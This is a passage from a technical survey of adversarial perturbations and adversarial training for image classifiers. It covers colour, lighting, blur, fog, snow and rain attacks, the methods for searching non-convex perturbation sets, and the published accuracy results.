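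How much adversarial training helps depends on which variations the training data lack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training with a learned model of hue change did worse than the baseline methods. House numbers already come in many colours, so the networks had learned to handle hue changes from the ordinary data.

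At every training step, Zhao and colleagues searched over the curve weights with 50 steps of gradient ascent. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 network on their own attack and two others, ReColorAdv and ColorFool. ColorFool (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours parts of a picture at random within ranges that people see as natural.

| Training | Unaltered | Colour curves | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
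|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| L-infinity | 86.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| Colour curves | 87.2% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Training on curves transferred well to ColorFool, which was not used in training, but not to ReColorAdv. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to scale, since ColorFool and the curves recolour large areas evenly while ReColorAdv makes more local changes. L-infinity training helped most against ReColorAdv but left the network more vulnerable to ColorFool than ordinary training did.

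Laidlaw and Feizi had already found that L-infinity training works against ReColorAdv. They took an ordinary network and trained it further on batches that were half clean and half adversarial:

| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | ReColorAdv, RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV | 88.7% | 45.8% | 43.5% |
| L-infinity | 84.8% | 50.6% | 74.9% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 81.3% |

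TRADES is another training method for small pixel changes, but the network it trained here appears to have been larger than the others, so its row is not a clean comparison. Surprisingly, the L-infinity row shows that training on small, independent pixel changes protected better against ReColorAdv than training on ReColorAdv did, although it lowered clean accuracy by about four more points. Laidlaw and Feizi attribute the overlap to both attacks changing pixels one by one without moving anything. The search may also have played a part, because an attack with tens of thousands of parameters is hard to run to convergence during training. It took 100 steps in training and 300 in testing, and the ReColorAdv-trained network's accuracy was 50.2% under 100 steps but 45.8% under 300.

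These results suggest that pixel-based training helps against small recolourings that differ from one colour to the next, but helps little or not at all when the whole picture changes colour.

*Adversarial Color Film* (2022) reports much higher accuracy, over 95% on adversarial images, after training on a ready-made dataset of images seen through coloured film. This training does not repeat the search for adversarial films as the network learns, and the result would count as robust accuracy only if the attacker chose each film anew against the trained network.

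### Lighting as physics

Recolouring treats a picture as a flat array of colours. Real light falls on solid objects, and how bright a surface looks depends on which way it faces. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, therefore change the lighting of a three-dimensional model and compute the picture from it. For a matt surface with colour ρ, facing in direction n, their renderer gives the pixel value

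$$I=\rho\sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}U_{l,m}\,c_l\,Y_l^m(n)$$

The functions Y are spherical harmonics, fixed patterns of light and dark on a sphere around the object. The pattern with l = 0 is even light from all sides, the three with l = 1 are brighter on one side than on the other, and higher values of l give finer patterns. The constants cₗ describe how a matt surface blurs each pattern. The attacker controls the coefficients U, 49 for each colour channel and 147 in total. The constants are zero for odd l from 3 upwards, so 18 of the 49 coefficients in each channel have no effect on the picture.

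For a fixed object, each pixel value is a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients. The renderer can therefore compute exactly how each coefficient affects each pixel, which lets the attack follow gradients. An attack normally needs fewer than ten steps and takes a few seconds. Leaving out fine patterns also keeps the light fairly natural. However, the method assumes a simplified scene in which surfaces have no shine, objects cast no shadows and all light comes from far away.

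Liu and colleagues also restricted the light to daylight, with one parameter for haze and two for the sun's position. They still found lighting that fooled the network, but with more difficulty. In another test, they chose lighting that fooled the network from five viewpoints at once, and this lighting fooled it from 64.2% of viewpoints overall.

For the training test, they added just 100 rendered pictures of oranges to CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and updated the lighting of these pictures in every pass through the data. They then photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector threw different patterns of light on them. Average accuracy over five networks on the 500 photographs was:

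| Training data | Photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 alone | 4.6% |
| With 100 renders under random lighting | 40.4% |
| With 100 renders under adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test stayed at about 77% in all three cases. The gains are large, and they were measured on real photographs, which few tests of adversarial training use. However, every one of those photographs and every added render showed an orange, so a network that had only become more likely to label a round object on a plain background as an orange would also have scored higher. Much of the gain came simply from adding rendered oranges. The further 25 points may not be due to the search alone, because the random and adversarial lighting had different limits. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Wong and Kolter avoid the renderer by learning lighting changes from photographs.

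### When colour decides the label

All these attacks rely on the assumption that recolouring leaves the correct label unchanged. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, but less safe for ImageNet, which has separate classes for the red fox, the grey fox and the Arctic fox. The assumption fails for a close-up of a single traffic light lamp, where colour alone identifies the signal and a hue shift of one third turns red to green. The same shift makes a ripe tomato look unripe. In microscope slides, a common pair of dyes colours cell nuclei blue-purple and the material around them pink, so a large hue shift can erase the distinction that a pathologist looks for. A small range of hue shifts would still be a sensible perturbation set for these slides, because their shade varies between laboratories.

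Training on too wide a range of hue shifts gives the network contradictory targets. Let x be a close-up of a red lamp, x′ the same image with a green lamp, and S(x) the set of allowed perturbations of x. If every hue shift is allowed, S(x) contains x′ and S(x′) contains x. To be robust on x, the network must classify every image in S(x) as red, so it misclassifies x′, whose correct label is green. It can be robust on at most one of the two, so robust accuracy over such pairs cannot exceed 50%, whatever the training method.

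Tests with people can help set the limits. Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the objects in their pictures remained recognizable. In a user study by Zhao and colleagues, their curves produced more acceptable pictures than ColorFool did. However, a picture can look acceptable and still show the wrong signal. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, includes Hosseini and Poovendran's attack and screens participants for colour blindness.

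In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their attack shines a spotlight on the workspace and searches over six parameters, including the lamp's colour, brightness and height. In simulation, the most damaging spotlight reduced the success rates on three sets of tasks from 81%, 89% and 58% to zero. Training on images with random changes in saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue, with hue varied across the full colour wheel, raised the success rates under attack to 79%, 93% and 47%.

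The defence seems to have made the model stop using colour, a drawback that appeared when Watanabe and colleagues asked a real robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In ordinary light, the model trained with hue changes succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model. A robot that cannot tell the balls apart would choose correctly about half the time. The model trained with hue changes also kept up to 90.5% success on grey images, which is further evidence that it was ignoring colour.

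Watanabe and colleagues' remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps all the random changes except hue. They write the method as a min-max problem but replace the inner search with random draws because the search would take too much computation, so in practice it is data augmentation. With ChromaGuard, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials with the coloured balls in ordinary light and in 88.8% under the spotlight, which could shine red, green or blue, a kind of change that the training images did not include. On a task where colour did not matter, it succeeded in 67.5% of trials under attack. Each figure rests on only 40 or 80 trials, but the gap between 95.0% and 48.8% is far too wide to be chance.

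## Blur, fog, snow and rain written as formulas

Hue shifts and colour curves compute each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, while fog, snow and rain come between the camera and the scene. Image processing and computer graphics have long had formulas for these effects, and an attacker can use gradient ascent when the formula is differentiable.

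### Blur as a weighted average

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'_p=\sum_{q}k_q\,x_{p+q},\qquad \sum_q k_q=1$$

This operation is a convolution, and the table of weights k is its kernel. For example, the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) turns a sharp edge with pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 into the ramp 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, so its blur has one free parameter, the disc's radius. Gaussian blur also has one, the width of its kernel. Blur from a short, steady movement has two, the length and direction of the line along which the kernel averages pixels.

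*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose every weight in the kernel separately. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, its blur attack starts from a uniform 5 by 5 kernel, in which every weight is 0.04, and can change each weight by up to 0.025. Every kernel within this bound blurs strongly, so the attack normally can't leave the image unchanged. The stated bound doesn't require the weights to sum to 1, so the attacker could raise all 25 by the full amount and brighten the image by 62.5%, which blurring doesn't do.

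For ImageNet, Nan and colleagues keep the limit of 0.025 but use a 15 by 15 kernel, where equal weights would each be only 0.0044. The weights can therefore become negative, as they are in sharpening filters. Unless the code adds further constraints, the allowed kernels include much more than blurs.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, keep the kernel fixed and vary the amount of blur across the picture. Their blur attack is one of 19 that they built to test networks on perturbations absent from training. If G(x) is a copy of the picture x blurred by a Gaussian kernel, the new pixel is

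$$x'_p=(1-d_p)\,x_p+d_p\,G(x)_p$$

The attacker chooses one value of d per pixel, about 50,000 for a 224 by 224 image. The limit on d is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the strength of the attack. The attack smooths these values so that neighbouring pixels blur by similar amounts. The result is closer to uneven focus than to the motion blur Kaufmann and colleagues intend to approximate, because a Gaussian kernel has no direction.

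### Adversarial motion blur

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, first tried giving every pixel its own kernel. Each kernel's weights had to sum to 1, the pixel's own weight had to be the largest, and only a limited number could be nonzero. This attack fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 89.2% of pictures, but the pictures looked noisy rather than blurred because neighbouring pixels could blur in unrelated ways.

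Their main attack, ABBA, imitates an object that moves while the shutter is open. A separate network marks the most conspicuous object in the picture, which gives a mask S with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. ABBA then shifts the object and the background in N small steps and adds up the shifted copies:

$$x'_p=\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i(p)\,\Big[T_{i\theta_o/N}(S\odot x)+T_{i\theta_b/N}\big((1-S)\odot x\big)\Big]_p$$

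Here T shifts an image by the amount in its subscript, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses the total shifts of the object, θₒ, and the background, θ_b, each at most 40% of the image size along either axis, and the weights k, at most 15 of them nonzero. All object pixels share one set of weights, and all background pixels another. Shifting uses differentiable resampling, like the warps of Xiao and colleagues, so gradients can be computed for both the shifts and the weights. After ten steps of gradient ascent, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of images.

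ABBA differs from real motion blur mainly in its weights. A camera gathers light evenly while the shutter is open, so when an object moves at a steady speed, every shifted copy of it has the same weight. When Guo and colleagues kept the weights equal and optimized only the shifts, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 36.4%, so a little under half of ABBA's success depends on weights that steady motion cannot produce.

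The formula also adds the object to the background where they overlap after moving, whereas a real object hides what is behind it. It leaves a black gap where both have moved away.

Guo and colleagues tested whether a moving camera could reproduce the attack, keeping the weights equal and moving the object and background together. In a driving simulator with 70 cars, they computed a harmful movement for each car, moved the simulated camera along it and averaged the frames. The resulting pictures fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases, but three other networks in at most 14.6%. They also repeated the procedure by hand with a mobile phone for a few real objects, including a cup, adjusting the distance by trial. This shows that harmful motion blur can occur in a real photograph, but the chosen cases are too few to show how often it does.

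### Training on blurred pictures

To test whether ABBA can improve a classifier, Guo and colleagues trained one network on 1.1 million clean ImageNet pictures and another on 1.3 million pictures, including 0.2 million blurred by ABBA. The error on ImageNet-C's motion blur was 73.0% for the first network and 53.2% for the second. They did not train a third network on randomly blurred pictures, so the gain may come mostly from training on any motion blur. They also appear to have made the blurred pictures in advance instead of repeating the search during training.

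A second experiment used DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens blurred pictures, as a filter in front of Inception v3. Guo and colleagues compared the original version with one they had retrained on ABBA's pictures. The success rates of the attacks were:

| Filter | ABBA | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 36.4% |
| DeblurGANv2 | 31.4% | 15.2% |
| DeblurGANv2, retrained on ABBA | 22.9% | 26.4% |

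Retraining helped the filter against ABBA but made it worse against blur with equal weights, which ABBA can also choose. Training on the worst blurs in the set therefore made the filter worse on some of the others. Kireev and colleagues similarly found that training on noise of one strength did not protect against weaker noise. Neither attack in the table took the filter into account, so an attack on the filter and classifier together would probably succeed more often.

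Nan and colleagues ran adversarial training on blur, using the kernel with 25 free weights. On the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB, it raised accuracy under their blur attack from 57.4% to 61.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 9.6% to 20.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.7% to 78.3%. These are small gains for a network tested on the type of blur it trained on. But adversarial training was only a baseline in this work, and the tests used 512 images from each dataset, so a more careful training run might do better.

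Nan and colleagues' method, NAPPure, leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to undo the blur at test time. It searches for a clean picture and a blur kernel that together reproduce the input, using a diffusion model to score how natural the clean picture looks. It reached 86.9% robust accuracy on GTSRB and 66.4% on CIFAR-10, far above adversarial training. It also works for occlusion and warps if the defender knows which type of change to expect. The lead may be partly an artefact of weak attacks, because attacking NAPPure means following gradients through 500 randomized steps. On ImageNet blur, it barely beat an earlier purification method, at 21.5% to 20.8%.

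### Fog and distance

Fog affects a photograph in two ways. It scatters light from the object out of the line of sight, and it scatters daylight into the camera. The standard formula has one term for each effect:

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-bz}$$

J is the pixel value on a clear day, I is its value in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the distance z or the fog density b increases.

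Suppose a dark pixel with J = 0.2 shows an object 50 metres away, in fog with A = 0.9 and b = 0.02 per metre. Then t = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and I = 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.64, which is light grey. At 10 metres the pixel would be 0.33, and at 200 metres 0.89, almost the same as the fog. A brighter pixel with J = 0.8 becomes 0.86 at 50 metres. The difference between the two pixels at that distance shrinks from 0.6 to 0.22, because fog multiplies the difference between any two pixels at the same distance by t.

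The formula is easy to differentiate. The derivative of I with respect to b is z t (A − J), or about 12.9 for the dark pixel, so raising b by 0.001 brightens it by about 0.013. With only A and b free, a grid search would also cover the set well. Visibility is the natural way to bound the set. People can see contrast down to roughly 2%, and in fog with b = 0.02, contrast falls to that level at about 196 metres. Requiring a visibility of at least 100 metres would limit b to about 0.04.

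The distance z is difficult to obtain because an ordinary photograph does not record it. The programmer needs a depth sensor, a second camera or a network that estimates depth, and any error in z becomes an error in the fog. The formula also assumes that the fog has the same density and illumination everywhere, which is wrong for drifting fog banks and for headlights at night. It treats pixel values as amounts of light, but ordinary image files store them on a nonlinear scale. It also fades the camera's noise along with the scene, whereas a real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog.

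### Fog without distance

ImageNet-C avoids the problem by ignoring distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw a cloudy texture P, with values from 0 to 1, and blend it into the photograph. In their published code, the blend has the form

$$I=J\,t+mP\,(1-t),\qquad t=\frac{m}{m+c}$$

where m is the largest value in the picture and c sets the severity. This is the scattering formula with the roles of its two parts changed. The transmission t is now the same for the whole picture, and the fog's brightness mP varies from place to place. If the brightest pixel has the value 1, the mildest ImageNet-C fog, with c = 1.5, gives t = 0.4 everywhere. A kerb at the photographer's feet therefore loses as much contrast as a hill on the horizon, and a dark patch of texture may lie over the hill. A network could learn to look past such a texture without learning that distant objects fade more than near ones.

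The fog texture comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with values at the corners of a square. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random number, then fills in the middle of each side in the same way. It repeats both steps on ever smaller squares, with smaller random numbers each time. The early random numbers determine where the large banks of fog lie, and the later ones add fine detail.

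In the fog attack from the "unforeseen adversaries" benchmark, the attacker chooses the numbers that generate the fog texture. The texture comes from averaging and adding these numbers, which are differentiable operations, so gradient ascent works. A 224 by 224 picture needs roughly one number per pixel, so the attack has tens of thousands of parameters, compared with two in the scattering formula. The version by Kaufmann and colleagues caps each parameter at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the strength of the attack. The attacker can thicken the fog over whichever part of an object the network relies on most, whereas the thickness of real fog doesn't depend on the network.

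### Snow

The snow attack begins with a mostly empty grid with values at a few random points. A filter spreads each point into a small flake or streak, and the resulting layer covers parts of the photograph. The attacker controls each flake's brightness. Kaufmann and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the brightness values to 10, 15 or 25 on ImageNet and to 3, 4 or 5 on CIFAR-10. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the same paper, also let the attacker change the direction of the flakes. Their flakes fall at different angles, unlike in ImageNet-C, where all the flakes fall at the same angle.

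Optimized snow can cause more errors than random snow even when it is lighter. Kang and colleagues show examples in which the flakes became fainter during optimization. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures. It labelled 75.2% correctly when they were unaltered, 74.8% with snow at its random starting values and 3.1% after the snow was optimized.

Raters chose the correct label for 90.0% of the snowy pictures and 95.4% of the clean ones, and called 3.2% of the snowy pictures corrupted or ambiguous. The study's eight attacks did not include fog or blur.

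Like the fog texture, this snow does not depend on the scene behind it. Real flakes look larger near the camera, and distant ones merge into a white haze. The attack also adds only falling snow, so it leaves out how settled snow changes the look of roads and roofs.

### Training on adversarial fog and snow

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against each of their attacks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. For every batch they picked a random wrong label for each picture, ran ten steps of the attack towards that label and trained on the result. The strength varied at random up to a maximum, so the network also saw weaker versions. The tests used 200 steps at six strengths, and each entry below is the best accuracy that any training strength achieved:

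| Attack in training and testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |
| L-infinity | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |

An ordinary network labelled 86.7% of clean pictures correctly, so adversarial training nearly removed the effect of the mildest fog and snow. It also worked well at higher strengths. Kang and colleagues' normalized scores imply that a ResNet-50 without adversarial training averaged about 12% accuracy over the six fog strengths and 8% over the six snow strengths, while the adversarially trained networks in the table averaged 75% and 68%.

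Kang and colleagues chose the strengths of each attack to make the rows as similar as they could, so the rows do not show that fog is easier to resist than L-infinity changes. They stopped increasing the strength once accuracy fell below 25% or the pictures began to confuse people. Accuracy never fell below 25% for fog and snow, so the second limit evidently applied, and some of the strongest pictures may no longer show a recognizable object. The test attacks also aimed at one random wrong label per picture. Causing any wrong label would be easier, so the figures are probably higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

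These networks were trained and tested with the same generator. ImageNet-C's fog also comes from the diamond-square algorithm, so it would not be a held-out family for them either. Training in an L2 ball helped against snow but barely against fog.

### Haze, rain and moving particles

In *AdvHaze* (2021), Gao, Guo and colleagues used the scattering formula to add haze to photographs and mislead ImageNet classifiers. They did not study training against this attack.

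The bound on a haze attack matters most if the attacker may choose the transmission t separately for each pixel. In the worked example, a limit of t ≥ 0.37 lets the dark pixel take any value between 0.2 and 0.64, a change of up to 0.44, or about 112/255. Unless t must vary smoothly, neighbouring pixels could change independently, and the attack would become a pixel attack with a very large range that can only move values towards the colour of the haze. Tying t to distance removes nearly all of the attacker's freedom to choose it pixel by pixel.

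A rain layer can be built much like the snow layer, with longer streaks. A raindrop leaves a streak because it falls while the shutter is open, so the filter is a motion-blur kernel whose length and angle depend on the drop's speed, the wind and the exposure time. *It's Raining Cats or Dogs?* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that generates streaks by simulating the camera's exposure and optimizes the factors that shape them, against both classifiers and object detectors. A later version also trains on adversarial rain, but it trains a network that removes rain from images before they reach the classifier. Streaks alone leave out much of a real downpour, such as drops on the lens, reflections on wet roads and the mist that distant rain produces.

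In video, a snowflake in one frame must also be in a plausible place in the next. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) attacks motion estimation networks, which compute how far each pixel moves between two frames. Its renderer places snowflakes, raindrops or patches of fog in three-dimensional space and draws them consistently in both frames. The renderer is differentiable, so the attack can optimize the particles directly. Methods that had resisted small pixel changes well were especially vulnerable to this weather. Adding random, unoptimized weather to the training data made the networks more robust and added almost no overhead, so at least part of the benefit does not require an inner maximization.

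## Finding the worst case in a non-convex set

On rotations and shifts, ten random draws beat 200 steps of gradient ascent, but on colour curves gradient ascent easily beat random search. No search method suits every perturbation set, and a search that misses the worst case makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Why an Lp ball is easier to search

An Lp ball is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its images, but the set of rotated copies of a photograph is not. Averaging a copy tilted 30 degrees to the left with one tilted 30 degrees to the right gives a double exposure, which no rotation can produce. Gradient ascent on the pixels would leave this set immediately, and no simple formula gives the nearest rotated copy to project back onto.

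Searching over the nuisance parameter, such as an angle, avoids this problem because the permitted angles form an interval and projection only requires clipping. But the loss can rise and fall several times as the angle changes, so the search may stop at a local maximum below the worst case. This is less likely when adjusting thousands of pixel values, because some direction usually still raises the loss. A single angle can only increase or decrease, so the ascent ends when both directions lower the loss.

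Some sets are defined only by a limit on distance, with no convenient parameters, and projecting onto them can itself be an optimization problem. Some of the attacker's choices are also discrete. For example, an attacker can apply six operations in 6! = 720 different orders, and the loss has no gradient with respect to the order.

### Grids and random draws

A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. It needs no gradients and cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum, but the number of network evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At ten values per parameter, three parameters take 10³ = 1,000 evaluations per image, and eight take 10⁸ = 100 million. At 1,000 evaluations a second, searching three parameters takes one second per image, and searching eight takes about 28 hours.

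A grid can also miss failures between its points. Ten evenly spaced angles from −30 to 30 degrees are 6.7 degrees apart, and none falls between 10 and 16.7 degrees. A network that fails only between 11 and 16 degrees would pass the test.

For random draws, the cost depends on the share p of the set that fools the network. The probability that k draws include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

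If 5% of the perturbation set fools the network on a given image, ten random draws find a failure with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If this holds for every test image, the true robust accuracy is zero, but a test with ten draws per image would give about 60%. Finding a failure with 95% probability takes 59 draws, or about 3,000 if only 0.1% of the set fools the network.

Adding parameters often reduces p, the fraction of the set where the network fails. If a network fails only when every parameter is in the worse half of its range, the failures fill one eighth of a three-parameter set, and ten random draws find one 74% of the time. In an eight-parameter set, the failures fill 1/256, and ten draws find one 4% of the time.

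Using only ten draws matters less in training, because each pass through the data makes ten new draws for every image. If ten draws have a 40% chance of finding a failure on an image, a network that never improved would meet a failure on that image in about 40 of 100 passes. This may be why worst-of-ten training worked well for rotations, even though ten draws are too few for a test.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared random draws with a grid search in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-50 that labelled 74% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy against rotations of up to 20 degrees combined with shifts and scaling was 49% under random draws and 46% under a grid search. Under random draws, its accuracy was 59% against shifts alone but 60% against shifts combined with scaling. These cannot both be the true worst-case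 accuracies, because the combined set contains every pure shift and its worst-case accuracy therefore cannot be higher.

### Gradient ascent with restarts

Gradient ascent updates the perturbation's parameters in the same way as it updates pixels. The search restarts from several random points to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local maximum, and keeps the worst image it finds. With T steps and R restarts, it needs T × R forward and backward passes through the network.

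Restarting gradient ascent helps only if some starting points lead to perturbations the network misclassifies. Suppose 5% of the set causes misclassification and 20% of starting points lead there. Five restarts of ten steps each then succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Fifty random draws succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and take less compute because they need no gradients.

Gradient ascent does better than random sampling, however, when failures are rare but easy to reach. In a set with tens of thousands of parameters, failures might fill a billionth of the volume and still lie uphill from nearly every starting point, so random draws would almost never find one but a single ascent usually would. This fits the earlier results, since the rotation set has three parameters and the colour curves have 192.

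### Penalties and difficult projections

When a set has only a distance limit, a penalty can replace the projection. The search then maximizes

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

If the weight λ is too small, the search ends outside the set, and the image it finds doesn't count as a successful attack. If λ is too large, the penalty dominates near the boundary, and the search may miss failures there. The best value differs between images, so an attack may have to repeat the ascent for several values of λ. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of penalty in one of their perceptual attacks.

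The alternative is to compute the projection numerically, but a rough approximation can ruin the attack. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) showed this in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* for the Wasserstein distance, which treats the brightness of a picture as a pile of sand. The distance between two pictures is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Shifting the picture slightly is therefore a small change, although it may alter many pixel values a lot.

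An earlier attack approximated the projection onto this set. Wu and colleagues tested the approximation on random vectors. Projecting onto a ball of radius 0.5 should have left these vectors exactly 0.5 from the centre, but the approximation left them between 0.27 and 0.44 from it, depending on the settings. It also pulled inward points that were already inside the ball and should not have moved. In an attack with small steps, each projection therefore undid much of the previous step's progress.

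Their exact method works on the transport plan Π, a table of how much brightness moves from each pixel to each other pixel. If G is the plan after a gradient step, C the table of distances between pixels and δ the permitted amount of work, the projection minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|\Pi-G\|^2+\lambda\big(\langle\Pi,C\rangle-\delta\big)$$

over all plans that move the right amount of brightness out of each pixel. For a fixed λ this is easy, because the problem splits into one small problem per pixel. If the resulting plan takes too much work, the method raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ. Each round halves the interval that contains the right value, and 15 rounds were often enough. For ImageNet pictures the full table would have billions of entries, so Wu and colleagues let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 neighbourhood.

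On the same CIFAR-10 network and radius, accuracy was 85.7% under the earlier attack with its original settings, 65.6% with better settings and 3.4% with the exact projection. The Wasserstein ball is convex, so non-convexity cannot explain these differences.

### Dividing the parameter space

GeoRobust, proposed by Wang and colleagues, searches without gradients but evaluates more points where failures seem likely. It measures the margin, the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means an error. GeoRobust evaluates the margin at the centre of the permitted region, cuts the region into thirds along each parameter and evaluates the new centres. It then keeps dividing the boxes that are most promising for their size. It gives large boxes some preference, since the margin may be much lower elsewhere in a large box than at its centre.

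How much lower the margin can go depends on how fast it can change. If it changes by at most K per degree, then it is at least m − Kσ everywhere in a box of angles with half-width σ and margin m at the centre. For example, if a box is four degrees wide, m = 0.6 and K = 0.2, the margin is at least 0.2 throughout, so no angle in the box fools the network. If K is 0.4 instead, the bound is −0.2 and the box needs further division. Computing the smallest valid K for a large network is impractical, so GeoRobust divides any box that would be the most promising one for some value of K.

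GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image for four parameters on ImageNet, and it measured 46% accuracy under combined rotations, shifts and scaling, the same as the grid. The number of rounds it needs still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found is within K(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum, so halving this bound takes about 2ⁿ times as many rounds, or 8 times as many for three parameters and 256 for eight.

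GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, based on a lower bound for the margin. However, it estimates K from the steepest slope between the points it has evaluated, and the slope could be steeper elsewhere, so the verified accuracy is an estimate, not a proof. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, the verified accuracy was between 1.6 and 23 percentage points below the accuracy under attack.

### Chaining several changes

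A real photograph can be tilted, dim and yellowish at the same time. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that chains six changes:

- hue: any shift around the colour wheel
- saturation: a factor between 0.7 and 1.3
- brightness: an amount between −0.2 and 0.2 added to every pixel value
- contrast: a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 on every pixel value
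- rotation: up to 10 degrees either way
- pixel changes: an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet

If Aₖ is one of these changes and π is the order, the attacked image is

$$x'=A_{\pi(6)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))\big)$$

The order in which perturbations are applied affects the result. Adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, but multiplying first gives 0.85. An appendix to *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* measures the effect on an ImageNet network trained against L-infinity changes. A hue shift followed by pixel changes fooled the network on 72.3% of the images it had labelled correctly, while the reverse order fooled it on 64.6%. The reverse order is probably weaker because the hue shift disturbs a pixel pattern that the search had fitted to the original colours.

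For a given order, the attack optimizes one change at a time. It applies the change to the image that the previous changes produced, takes up to ten gradient steps on that change's parameter, and moves on to the next. The search is greedy, so it picks the hue shift that does the most damage immediately, even if another would combine better with the rotation that follows. In the full attack on a CIFAR-10 network, it still succeeded on 95.8% of images, compared with 72.0% for a joint search over all the parameters. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint search has too many variables to optimize well.

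To choose the order, the attack replaces it with a table of weights Z, in which zᵢⱼ says how strongly change j counts at position i. Every row and every column adds up to 1. At each position, the attack computes all six changed versions of the current image and blends them:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{6} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\,\delta_j)$$

Here δⱼ is the parameter of change j. The loss on the final blend is differentiable with respect to Z, so a gradient step can raise the weights that increase the loss. The attack then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1 again, and a standard assignment algorithm turns the table into an actual order. In testing, the attack repeats this up to five times. The blended image is used only to obtain gradients and normally isn't in the perturbation set, so the resulting order need not be the worst one.

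Hsiung and colleagues also compared their search with a grid over the five non-pixel changes, keeping the order of the changes fixed. With ten values per parameter, such a grid has 100,000 points, while their search takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradient steps with five restarts. Their search succeeded more often than the grids they tried. A grid was clearly the stronger method in the rotation study of Engstrom and colleagues, but it covered only three parameters. A grid over five has to be much coarser to keep the computation manageable.

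### Training against the chain

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) uses the chained attack as its inner maximization. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks already trained against L-infinity changes. They took seven gradient steps for each of the six changes, or 42 per image, compared with seven per image for Mądry and colleagues. One version of GAT randomizes the order of the changes and another learns it. Training the random version on ImageNet took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

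The accuracies of ResNet-50 networks against each change on its own were:

| Data and training | Unaltered | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.0% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 79.5% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual | 82.4% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 41.2% |
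| CIFAR-10, GAT, learned order | 82.1% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 46.6% |
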